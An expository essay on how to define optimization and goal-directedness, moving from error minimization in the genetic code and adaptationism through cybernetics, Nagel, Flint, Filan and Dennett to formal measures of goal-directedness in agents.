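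One measure of similarity between amino acids is polar requirement, which reflects how an amino acid interacts with water. The codon UCU codes for serine, which has a value of 7.5. Of the nine possible one-letter changes to UCU, three still give serine. The other six give amino acids with values of 5.0, 5.4, 4.8, 6.6, 6.6 and 7.0. The average squared difference from serine over all nine changes is 2.2. A code's overall score is the average over all one-letter changes, excluding changes to or from stop codons, and a lower score means that errors do less damage.

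Haig and Hurst (1991), in *A quantitative measure of error minimization in the genetic code*, compared the real code with 10,000 random ones. They kept the groups of codons that share an amino acid and shuffled the 20 amino acids among the groups. Only two random codes scored better than the real one. Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, repeated the comparison with a million random codes and several ways of counting errors.

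| Errors counted | Better codes per million |
|---|---|
| All three letters, equally | 114 |
| First letter only | 2,964 |
| Second letter only | 221,633 |
| Third letter only | 88 |
| All three, weighted by estimated reading errors | 1 |

The real code scores about 13 bits on Yudkowsky's measure if all errors count equally, and about 20 bits with the weights. The weights raise the score this much because cells seldom misread the second letter, where the real code is unexceptional. Freeland and Hurst based the weights on laboratory studies of reading errors, but called their estimates "rather crude". The famous figure also comes from finding a single better code, so the true rate of better codes could easily be several times higher.

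They chose polar requirement because it had given the strongest result among the four chemical properties that Haig and Hurst tried. This is a mild form of choosing the target afterwards, but we can put an upper limit on its effect. If 114 random codes in a million do as well as the real one on its best property, at most about 456 in a million, or fewer than one in 2,000, would do equally well on at least one of the four.

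A worse mistake would be to derive the measure of similarity from the code itself. Biologists could, for instance, call two amino acids similar if evolution has often replaced one with the other. But such replacements are more common between amino acids with neighbouring codons, because a single mutation can turn one codon into the other. The real code would then score well partly because we had used it to define success. Buhrman, van der Gulik and colleagues (2009), in *Some mathematical refinements concerning error minimization in the genetic code*, warn against such measures.

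Buhrman and colleagues also calculated the best possible code under Haig and Hurst's rules. With all errors counted equally, it scores 3.49, compared with 5.19 for the real code and an average of 9.41 for random ones. The real code is about 71% of the way from average to best. Shuffling 20 amino acids gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ codes, so even if only 114 in a million are better, that is nearly 300 trillion codes. A code that looks almost perfect by the share of codes it beats can therefore be merely good by its distance from the optimum.

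The choice of alternative codes for comparison also matters. Some organisms use slightly different genetic codes, which are not in Haig and Hurst's set because they divide the codons into different groups. Buhrman and colleagues therefore allowed the groups to change, which increased the number of possible codes to about 5.9 × 10⁴⁵, and then relaxed the rules further. Using a slightly modified score that included the stop codons, they found that the real code stood out more as the set grew.

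Freeland and Hurst concluded that selection had probably shaped the code, but Buhrman and colleagues note that other mechanisms could also have made it resistant to errors. A high score is evidence against a random shuffle, just as 15 heads in 20 tosses is evidence against a fair coin, but neither result is enough to establish the cause. The resistance could be a spandrel. Amino acids that cells make by the same chemical pathway tend to have codons with the same first letter, so similar amino acids might have ended up with similar codons without any selection against errors. Freeland and Hurst replied that the code should then limit the damage mainly from errors in the second and third letters, which leave the first unchanged, but it actually does well on the first and third.

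### Where the debate stands

Few biologists believe that every trait is optimal, and the remaining dispute is largely about whether any general claim is worth testing. Zhang argues that adaptationism, as currently formulated, cannot be tested without making arbitrary choices, and that nobody has shown why such a test is needed. One difficulty is that selection and other causes often work together. If a gene has one helpful effect and one harmful effect, selection may spread both. The harmful effect then depends on both selection and its link to the helpful one, and we have no clear way to say how much each contributed.

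Individual models can still succeed or fail. In a test on fig wasps described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality*, a model correctly predicted that mothers would produce more daughters than sons, but seldom predicted the exact proportions. The researchers argued that biologists must test a model's assumptions as well as its predictions before drawing conclusions from such a result.

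Describing selection as optimization also has a mathematical limit. Metz (2008) gives the conditions under which natural selection maximizes a population's growth rate or the average number of offspring. Roughly, the possible types must rank in the same order in every environment that can arise. This can fail because a successful type changes the environment for the others. Suppose type A spreads among B, B spreads among C, and C spreads among A. Selection then favours a different type at each stage, so no fixed ranking describes where it is heading, just as no ranking fits Herb's preferences for shares.

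Even without such a circle, selection need not improve a population. Lewontin imagined a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays without helping it find more food. The mutation spreads, but no more young survive than before, and the population may even shrink if the extra young attract predators.

A male dung fly's best mating duration also depends slightly on what other males do. When biologists included this effect in Parker's model, the prediction hardly changed, so a fixed target is a good approximation for this trait.

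## A ball in a bowl, a bottle cap and robustness to disturbance

Unlike a thrown ball, a homing torpedo corrects its course when something disturbs it. This difference suggests another restriction on targets, that a system has a target only if it reaches that target from many starting points and despite disturbances. An observer may still choose the target after watching the system, but then has to move the system somewhere else and see whether it still reaches the target.

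### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave an early version of this reply. The paper helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

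In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but denied that it covered every machine. A roulette wheel is built to behave without purpose. A clock is useful to its owner, but its hands are not heading for any final position. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in itself because it uses negative feedback, meaning that its error controls what it does next. If it points to the left of its target, it turns right, and it turns less as the error shrinks.

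The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions far too loose. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. Taylor also took "correlation" in its ordinary sense, as any mutual relation between two things. A stone on a beach then behaves as the tide goes out and ends up in a definite relation to the water. Another of Taylor's examples, discussed in *Teleology* (Tugby, 2024), is a pendulum that returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind.

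The 1943 paper's one defence against the pendulum was that only active behaviour could be purposeful. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and a pendulum moves on energy from the wind. But the requirement also excludes a soaring hawk, which may well be hunting, because Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a bird's soaring flight as passive. It does not exclude a candle flame, which releases its own energy and regains its shape after a draught.

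Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. They continued to judge purpose by behaviour. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they imagined a car chasing a man to run him down, and asked what difference it would make to our analysis if sensors and mechanical controls replaced the driver. The designer's intentions do not determine a machine's purpose either. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites their example of a weapon that turns out to be organized to kill innocent people, against its designer's wishes.

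Judging by behaviour across many situations rules out the stone as an optimizer, because if someone carries it ten metres up the beach, it stays there. The pendulum is harder to rule out, because it comes back every time it is pushed away.

### Nagel and the marble

The philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the account with two conditions. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Nagel's example was the blood of mammals, which is about 90% water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, which brings the level back to about 90%.

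A marble in a bowl meets both conditions too. Nagel accepted that if such cases counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the concept would be superfluous. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem.

Nagel tried to solve this problem by requiring the variables that govern the system to be independent, so that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. When a marble of mass m is a small distance x from the bottom of a shallow bowl with radius of curvature R, a force of about mgx/R pushes it back, where g is gravitational acceleration. The marble's position fixes the force, so the two are not independent. In a Watt governor, the angle of the arms and the speed of the steam engine are independent, because if we unhook the governor from the engine, the arms can be at any angle whatever the engine's speed. Only the linkage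 makes one depend on the other.

Nagel did not say exactly which variables had to be independent, so Bedau tested several versions of the condition, including one that requires complexity instead of independence.

| Requirement | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature |
| At least two independent restoring forces | Admits a steel pendulum above a magnet |
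| Independent restoring forces that are coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond only to the blood and not to each other |
| Disturbing forces independent of restoring forces | Excludes most working goal-directed systems, since they match one to the other |
| The same, except for the match that the system's own structure produces | Admits the marble, because shattering the bowl also destroys the match |
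| No simple, direct causal link between the two | Admits a pendulum with enough complicated machinery attached |

The fifth version is closest to what Nagel meant by the governor, and Bedau's answer to it seems right. Both the marble and the engine need a particular arrangement of parts, because gravity alone does not return a marble to the bottom of a bowl and the laws of mechanics alone do not keep an engine at a steady speed. If we turn the bowl upside down, the marble rolls off, and if we connect the governor the wrong way round, the engine speeds up out of control.

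According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel himself called it an open question whether the distinction always has an objective basis, or whether the same system may fall on either side depending on one's perspective.

Bedau concluded that a goal-directed system must also involve value. Suppose an animal keeps its balance with an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The marble moves just as it would in an ordinary bowl, but its movement now benefits the animal, so it is part of a goal-directed system. Like Broome's rule about outcomes, this requires an observer to decide what is good before deciding what has a goal. It also has trouble with a torpedo that turns round and pursues the submarine that fired it. The torpedo is still steering, but Bedau's allowance for behaviour that someone only intended to be of value doesn't cover it, because nobody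 intended this.

*Teleology* suggests a simpler response. Nagel already accepted that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, so we could say that the marble is goal-directed, but much less so than a homing missile.

### A large basin and a small target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on.

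One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly moves x a small step downhill on the function (x² − 2)². If someone changes the guess to 3 halfway through, the program still ends at 1.414. Some first guesses fail, though Flint states that any number will work. With the step size in the published code, a guess of 0 never moves because the slope there is zero, a guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and guesses above about 22.4 grow without limit. A description of a basin can be wrong, unlike a post-hoc target, because it includes predictions about runs that nobody has watched.

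We can apply the definition to three other systems in the same way.

| | Ball in a bowl | Rock at rest on a beach | Growing tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin | Ball anywhere in the bowl | Rock in one piece | Any living tree or seed in good soil |
| Target | Ball at the bottom | Rock in one piece | Fully grown tree |
| Is the target much smaller? | Yes | No, they are the same | Yes |
| After a disturbance | The ball rolls back | A broken-off chip stays off | Lost branches regrow |
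| Optimizing system? | Yes, weakly | No | Yes |

The ball qualifies, but only for a narrow range of disturbances. It recovers from a push, but not from someone putting a barrier in its way. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the combined system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The combined system is also more fragile in one respect, since changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot.

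The rock is not an optimizing system because it never moves from a larger set of configurations to a smaller one. Choosing its exact position as the target does not help, because if someone moves the rock a metre, it stays there. But a rock released anywhere on a steep hillside rolls to the foot of the hill, and if we carry it back up, it rolls down again. The rock and the hill together are therefore an optimizing system for the same reason as the ball and the bowl.

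A pruned tree may grow different branches, but it still reaches its full size. Many kinds of tree can regrow from a stump. The tree has no separate part that does the optimizing, but Flint's definition does not require one. The definition needs a time limit, because every tree eventually dies and rots. Flint suggests either setting one or assuming that the system has an outside source of power.

### Why one run is not enough

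A target fitted to a single run usually fails this test. The three-step twitching robot was going to twitch left, right, right, and the indicator function made exactly that history its target. If someone forces the first twitch to the right, the robot's policy then prescribes right and left, so the history becomes right, right, left. No later twitch could restore the target history, because the forced twitch is already part of the record. Similarly, if we turn over one of the 20 tossed coins, nothing turns it back. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, makes the same point about a car that travels from one place to another. One trip does not show that the car drives itself. To show that, we have to vary its starting point and the traffic it meets.

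The test therefore depends on what a system would do as well as on what it did. Tugby discusses a cat crouching in front of a hole that nothing comes out of. Its behaviour fits the goals of catching a mouse and catching a bird equally well, just as 20 heads fit both "heads" and "teads". We can distinguish the two goals by asking what the cat would chase if a mouse or a bird appeared.

Requiring a system to reach its target also excludes some real attempts. Rosenblueth and colleagues described how a machine that corrects its course too strongly overshoots, turns back, overshoots further and finally misses. If it does this every time, it has no basin leading to the target, although it is clearly tracking something. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation outright is a different kind of exception. It solves the same sort of problem as Flint's square-root program,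 but it has no running guess that could be disturbed, so it lacks that program's kind of recovery.

### Friction, billiard balls and the observer

The definition still includes many systems. A cup of coffee approaches room temperature whether it starts hot or cold, and does so again if we reheat it. Dissipative systems, which lose energy to their surroundings, tend to settle into a small set of states called an attractor. If the attractor is small compared with its basin, the system qualifies.

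Near the bottom of a bowl, a marble of mass m moves like the spring with friction, with mg/R as the stiffness and c again as the strength of the friction. We can plot each starting state as a point on a graph of position against velocity, so that a range of starting states covers an area. Friction slows fast marbles more than slow ones, which squeezes the area along the velocity axis at the rate c/m. After a time t, the area is exp(−ct/m) times its original size. If c/m is 1 per second, the area shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 in ten seconds. Without friction, c is zero and the area never shrinks. The force toward the bottom is the same, but the marble rolls back and forth forever and does not count as optimizing.

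Flint gives billiard balls as an example of a system that does not count as optimizing. If we move one ball while the others are rolling, the balls come to rest in different places than they otherwise would have, so no particular arrangement is the target. But Flint's target for a tree includes many different shapes, so we could just as well choose "all balls at rest, wherever they are" as the target for the table. The balls reach it from any start and despite any nudge. The target is also very small, because if we sort each ball's speed into ten equal bands, only one combination in 10¹⁶ has all 16 balls in the slowest band. The table therefore counts as optimizing only if we record the balls' speeds as well as their positions.

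Samengo argues that this dependence on description holds even at the level of basic physical laws. Those laws are reversible, so two different states never turn into the same one, and a complete description of a closed system never shows a set of states shrinking. The marble's friction sets the bowl's molecules moving in a slightly different pattern for each starting position, so a description that includes those molecules still contains the information about where the marble started.

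Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass only from right to left, so they all end up on the left. With 100 molecules, 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements become one. If we leave out the demon, the gas seems to have the goal of shrinking. But the demon must record where the molecules came from, which takes 100 bits of memory, and if we include that memory, the number of possible states has not fallen. Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing where to draw the agents' borders, and that almost any local decrease in entropy allows them to do this. They don't always do so, because assuming a goal is worthwhile only if it makes prediction easier.

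This goes a little too far, because choosing the description doesn't let observers choose the result. Once we decide to record the marble's position and velocity, friction determines whether its states converge, and we can be wrong about how much friction there is. As with the economist's bundles of goods, the danger is changing the description after seeing the outcome.

### The bottle cap

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan attacked a related definition, on which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. Water stays in a bottle far more reliably with the cap on than with the cap missing or loose. Filan thought it absurd to say that the cap optimizes for this, since it is only a rigid object made by someone who wanted the water to stay in.

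The cap could fail Yudkowsky's description-length test, because "rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than anything involving a goal. Filan therefore added a second example, his liver, which is hard to describe simply. The liver does not optimize his bank balance, even though he would die and earn nothing without it, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would raise the balance much further.

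In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later argued that the definition also excludes real optimizers. Suppose a second thermostat takes over whenever the first one fails. The room would be just as warm without the first thermostat, so by this definition the first thermostat is not optimizing the temperature.

Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. But a bowl is also just a rigid object, so Filan's complaint applies equally to it. Because the bowl brings a marble back from the rim as well as keeping it in, the marble and bowl are an optimizing system under Flint's definition.

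Flint would answer that only the whole system counts, and that asking whether the bowl or the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This is reasonable for a tree, but less helpful for the problem that led Filan to write, which was how to tell whether a controller produced by machine learning is itself an optimizer. People may want to know this before they connect the controller to anything, and they can't work out which part to worry about from a definition that covers only whole systems.

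Filan's readers suggested several other ways to exclude the cap:

- One compared it with a superintelligent cap that was determined to stay on and had its own manufacturing equipment. An ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances, whereas this one would stay on even if people tried hard to remove it.
- Another required an optimizer to sense the state of something, have at least two possible actions, and connect the two in a way that tends to increase some quantity. A cap senses nothing, and a liver senses blood but not bank accounts. Bubbles rising through water are a borderline case, since it is unclear whether they have the "option" of going anywhere else.
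- A third proposed calling the cap "downstream from an optimizer", because a person designed it. Filan objected that by the proposed definition the Earth's crust would be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns.

The first suggestion fits Flint's view that optimization comes in degrees, but it needs a way to count circumstances, because a bottle cap survives any number of slightly different temperatures and we could count each as a separate circumstance. The second suggestion depends on how the system works, which is closer to what Filan wanted, and the third depends on where the system came from.

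One reader argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of observers. Bubbles in a boiling pot grow, split, merge and die much as bacteria do, and the reader thought we call bacteria agents only because we understand them less well. Filan disagreed, saying that even if he understood every step of a program that learns which of several options gives the highest reward, it would still seem to him to be optimizing.

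Filan wanted a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, so that someone could tell whether an algorithm is an optimizer by inspecting it, without running it. Flint's idea of retargetability partly meets this aim. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot in the valley take the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest, but no change that small to the ball or the valley would make the ball roll somewhere else. To change what a tree grows into, someone would have to alter the DNA in all its cells. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet found a definition that avoided his counterexamples and allowed this kind of inspection.

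## A lectern, a thermostat and the usefulness of assuming a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent really does have beliefs and desires. In *True Believers* (1981), he raised the case of a lectern as a problem for this theory. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there, and we would predict perfectly that it stays where it is. If that were enough for the lectern to have beliefs and desires, everything would have them.

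Dennett excluded the lectern because assuming it has a desire lets us predict nothing we didn't already know. We knew it would stay put, and chose the belief and the desire to match. His test is whether assuming a goal helps us predict what the system will do, so unlike Filan's proposal, it doesn't require us to find a goal by inspecting the system's parts.

### Predicting by assuming a goal

Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance, and had been developing it since *Intentional Systems* (1971). He compares it with two others. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, as a cook does in a small way when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as its designer intended, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. The intentional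 stance takes four steps:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to learn.
3. Work out what it ought to want, such as survival, food or comfort.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires in the light of those beliefs.

The second and third steps already limit which targets we may choose. Dennett allows false beliefs and strange desires, but only with a special explanation of how the system came to have them. Nothing in a lectern's situation could have given it a belief about where the centre of civilization is.

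Dennett applied the method generously, to chess programs, clams, thermostats and even lightning. He included lightning because an electrician worked out how to protect Dennett's water pump by thinking of lightning as wanting the best way to the ground but sometimes falling for a second-best one. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter rule that would exclude thermostats. Under his "unity condition", we may attribute a goal only if it unites episodes that otherwise have little in common. A dog might chase a rabbit, dig at its burrow or wait by a hedge, and "it wants the rabbit" covers all three. A thermostat does much the same thing every time, so a short rule about temperature and a switch covers every episode without mentioning a goal.

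Assuming goals seems useful for more than making up for our being bad at physics. Dennett imagines a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle and competes with a human to predict what will happen at a house. The human hears a woman learn on the telephone that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and hears her ask her husband to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same result after an enormous calculation and cannot understand how the human did it.

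The Martian has missed that the husband would still have arrived with wine if one road had been closed or one shop had run out. Calculating the single path he took does not show this. This robustness makes it useful to assume a goal here, and is also why the husband passes Flint's test for an optimizing system.

### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett wrote that we get "predictive leverage" from treating each other as having beliefs and desires. This leverage is how much better we predict a system when we assume it has a goal than when we don't. Dennett asked whether this makes goals real or merely convenient, and approached the question through a simpler kind of pattern.

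A printer produces a picture of 900 dots in alternating black and white bars, then changes some dots at random. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another way is to say "black and white bars" and list the exceptions. The list takes about 73 bits if the printer changed 1% of the dots and about 730 bits if it changed 25%, so this description still saves space. If the printer changed half the dots, the list takes 900 bits and the pattern is gone. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

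This resembles Yudkowsky's rule that a goal must shorten the description of what a system does. Dennett also dealt with a loophole in it, which is that a language might have a one-syllable name for the picture the printer produced. He pointed out that such a name has to belong to a general system for describing pictures, and a system that names every possible picture of 900 dots needs names of up to 900 bits. We could reserve a short name for a favourite picture, but we would have to choose it before seeing the printout.

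Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which help us predict how physical objects move even though they aren't physical objects themselves. He defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is as precisely defined as a centre of gravity but has no use. The twitching robot's indicator utility function is also precisely defined and has no use.

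Dennett calls his view mild realism. He holds that the patterns we see in behaviour are there to be found, and that people can be right or wrong about them. The philosopher Richard Rorty held that the patterns exist only in the observer's interpretation, while Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the patterns match structures in the brain. Dennett argues that no matching structure is needed, because selection can favour a good rule without anything representing it, just as the shape of a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics without representing them.

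Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. Some arrangements of the cells work as a computer, which could play chess. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to a few trillion cells hundreds of thousands of times, or by looking for the best move on the board. The second method is vastly quicker but less certain, since the program may play badly. In ordinary chess, Dennett says, assuming that an opponent wants to win usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. If we would otherwise treat all legal moves as equally likely, that gives us about 3.3 bits of information per move.

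Someone has to decide which groups of cells stand for which chess moves, and with enough freedom we could read a game of chess into any flickering grid. Millhouse (2021) therefore proposed judging how well a system instantiates a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the system that way. A short program can compute the interpretation for a well-instantiated pattern, so an interpretation that needs a separate entry for every move would fail this test.

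Dennett accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same data. One may use a simple pattern with many errors and the other a complicated pattern with few, and both can make money by betting on what comes next. He thinks there may be no further fact about which of them is right. Two different goals could then describe a system equally well. This still doesn't give the lectern a goal, because betting on its supposed desires wouldn't win money from someone who knows that furniture stays put.

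### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. They describe a system as a device if they specify directly how it responds to its inputs, and as an agent if they specify what it is trying to achieve. Each hypothesis gives some probability to the system's observed actions. If D is the probability under the device hypothesis and A the probability under the agent hypothesis, and both seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

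probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D).

Three informal examples illustrate the idea. A thrown stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo merely reacts to the board position, but describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

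In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves each, so there are about 280 trillion deterministic devices. An agent could have only one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon, and might make mistakes. The table converts their results to bits. A lower number means the hypothesis predicted the moves better, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in its favour.

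| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

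The system that took the slow route still counts as an agent because random wandering would hardly ever reach that balloon. The system that switched balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally. Without that allowance, the agent hypothesis needs 133 bits and is rejected.

The verdict on random movement is misleading because the comparison shows only which explanation is better, not whether either is good. Guessing each of the four directions with equal probability takes 2 bits per step, or 200 bits for 100 steps, so both hypotheses did slightly worse than guessing.

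The result also depends heavily on the short list of goals. The list did not include "avoid walls", a goal one might attribute to the system that turned at walls. Orseau and colleagues describe a general version that allows every goal a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. However, a program that contains a goal and a method of planning is also a device, since it turns inputs into outputs. The agent hypothesis can therefore never beat the device hypothesis by more than roughly the length of the planning program, however long we watch. If we penalize slow programs instead, the penalty counts the time devices spend planning but not the time agents do, so everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by penalizing complicated goals twice as heavily, which shows how much the answer depends on the observer's starting assumptions.

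### A mouse and a piece of cheese

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare predictions that assume a goal with uniform guessing, so a system that moves at random scores zero. In their basic example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right.

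Suppose we think the mouse wants the cheese, with utility 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. Real agents make mistakes, so predicting that it will always get the cheese would be too strict. MacDermott and colleagues instead use a soft-maximizing model, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's expected utility. If β is zero, the model chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the better action more reliably. They calculate the score with whichever β best predicts the mouse's behavior.

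If the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best β is about 1.1, which makes the model predict cheese with probability 0.9. The average log probability of what the mouse does is then

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47 bits.

Uniform guessing gives −1 bit, so the model does better by 0.53 bits.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
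| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 0% | 1 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because neither behavior looks accidental, but they mention that putting a minus sign on the avoiding mouse's score would distinguish the two. Multiplying every utility by 10 or adding a constant does not change the score. The score can be higher when a system makes more decisions and has more options each time.

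They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent had to travel from one top corner to the other without entering the cliff squares between them, while wind sometimes pushed it toward the cliff. Its score for the true reward fell from about 3.5 bits when 10% of its moves were random to almost zero when 90% were.

They also calculated a score without specifying the reward, using a neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's behavior. That score fell from about 38 bits to 0.1. The large gap at 10% probably arises because a soft-maximizing model predicts that serious mistakes will be rarer than minor ones, whereas these agents made mistakes just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere.

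In another experiment, the agent always acted optimally but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward (bits) | Score for the best utility found (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 49 |
| 2 | 31 | 46 |
| 3 | 24 | 48 |
| 4 | 27 | 51 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. The score for the best utility stayed high because the search found a narrower target, the goal squares nearest the agent's route. This target was mildly gerrymandered. It was fitted to what the agent did, and it predicted the agent's moves better than the reward the agent was actually optimal for. With only one goal square, the search did worse than the true reward, because it does not always find the best utility function.

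### Full marks for every mouse

The measure becomes trivial if we allow any utility function. The mouse has four deterministic policies, and their scores depend on which variables we allow in its utility function.

| Policy | Getting the cheese | Direction of travel | Cheese position and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always toward the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always away from the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 |
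| Always left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, every policy gets the top score of 1 bit under the indicator function, and the three-step twitching robot would get its top score of 3 bits. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say any measure of this kind needs a way to avoid it.

One remedy is to specify the utility function before looking at the behavior. If we say in advance that the mouse wants cheese, only half of the deterministic policies maximize utility.

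If we have no particular goal in mind, we can restrict the class of utility functions. If utility may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three possibilities: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or doesn't care. The policies "always left" and "always right" then score zero under all three. But this restriction may make us overlook what a system cares about. A mouse that loves the left-hand wall would look aimless if we recorded only whether it got the cheese, so MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none.

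Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, restrict the class of reward functions differently, by favouring those that are close to zero in most states. They ask how much more likely a policy is to come from optimizing such a reward than from picking actions at random. In small simulated worlds with ten states and four actions, they trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed put in some state, since optimal policies did this less often than random ones. This makes sense if rewards are rare, because an agent usually has to travel to reach them. A system that pursues many small goals might look random by this standard.

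Testing a system in new situations also helps. If the cheese is always on the left, "always toward the cheese" and "always left" produce the same behaviour, and both score 1 bit for wanting cheese. Moving the cheese to the right distinguishes them. MacDermott and colleagues caution that their score describes behaviour only in the situations used to calculate it, and suggest measuring how behaviour changes when someone intervenes. This test can give content even to a target chosen after the fact, because an indicator function written for the old situations contains no prediction for the new ones.

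### If we may choose the beliefs too

So far we have fixed the mouse's surroundings and varied only its goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let both vary. They represent a system's supposed beliefs and goals as an imaginary environment, called a teleo-environment, which includes a success signal that the system cannot see. The system's behaviour fits this description if no other behaviour would be more likely to produce at least one success in that environment, which need not resemble the real one.

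Every system fits some description of this kind. For example, if success is impossible in the imaginary environment, all behaviour is equally good. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the full proof that a system's behaviour can be the only optimal behaviour for some such environment exactly when it is deterministic. The proof constructs an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. This is similar to the version of Shah's construction in which one deviation forfeits all later utility.

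The result also shows a gap in an earlier remedy, which excludes the twitching robot's target by requiring utility to depend only on states of the world and not on actions. Suppose the robot wants only for a lamp to light up, and believes that the lamp will break forever if the robot ever twitches differently. Its goal is then an ordinary state of the world, but its strange belief makes its twitching optimal, as the indicator function did before. Restricting goals therefore helps only if we also restrict beliefs. MacDermott and colleagues do this by using the mouse's real environment, and Dennett does it by attributing the beliefs that a system has had a chance to form.

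McGregor and colleagues show that if a system faces no limits on memory or computation, we can't catch invented beliefs by checking whether they change sensibly as the system learns. Whatever beliefs we start with, updating them by Bayes' rule gives beliefs that still fit, provided that each update also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded.

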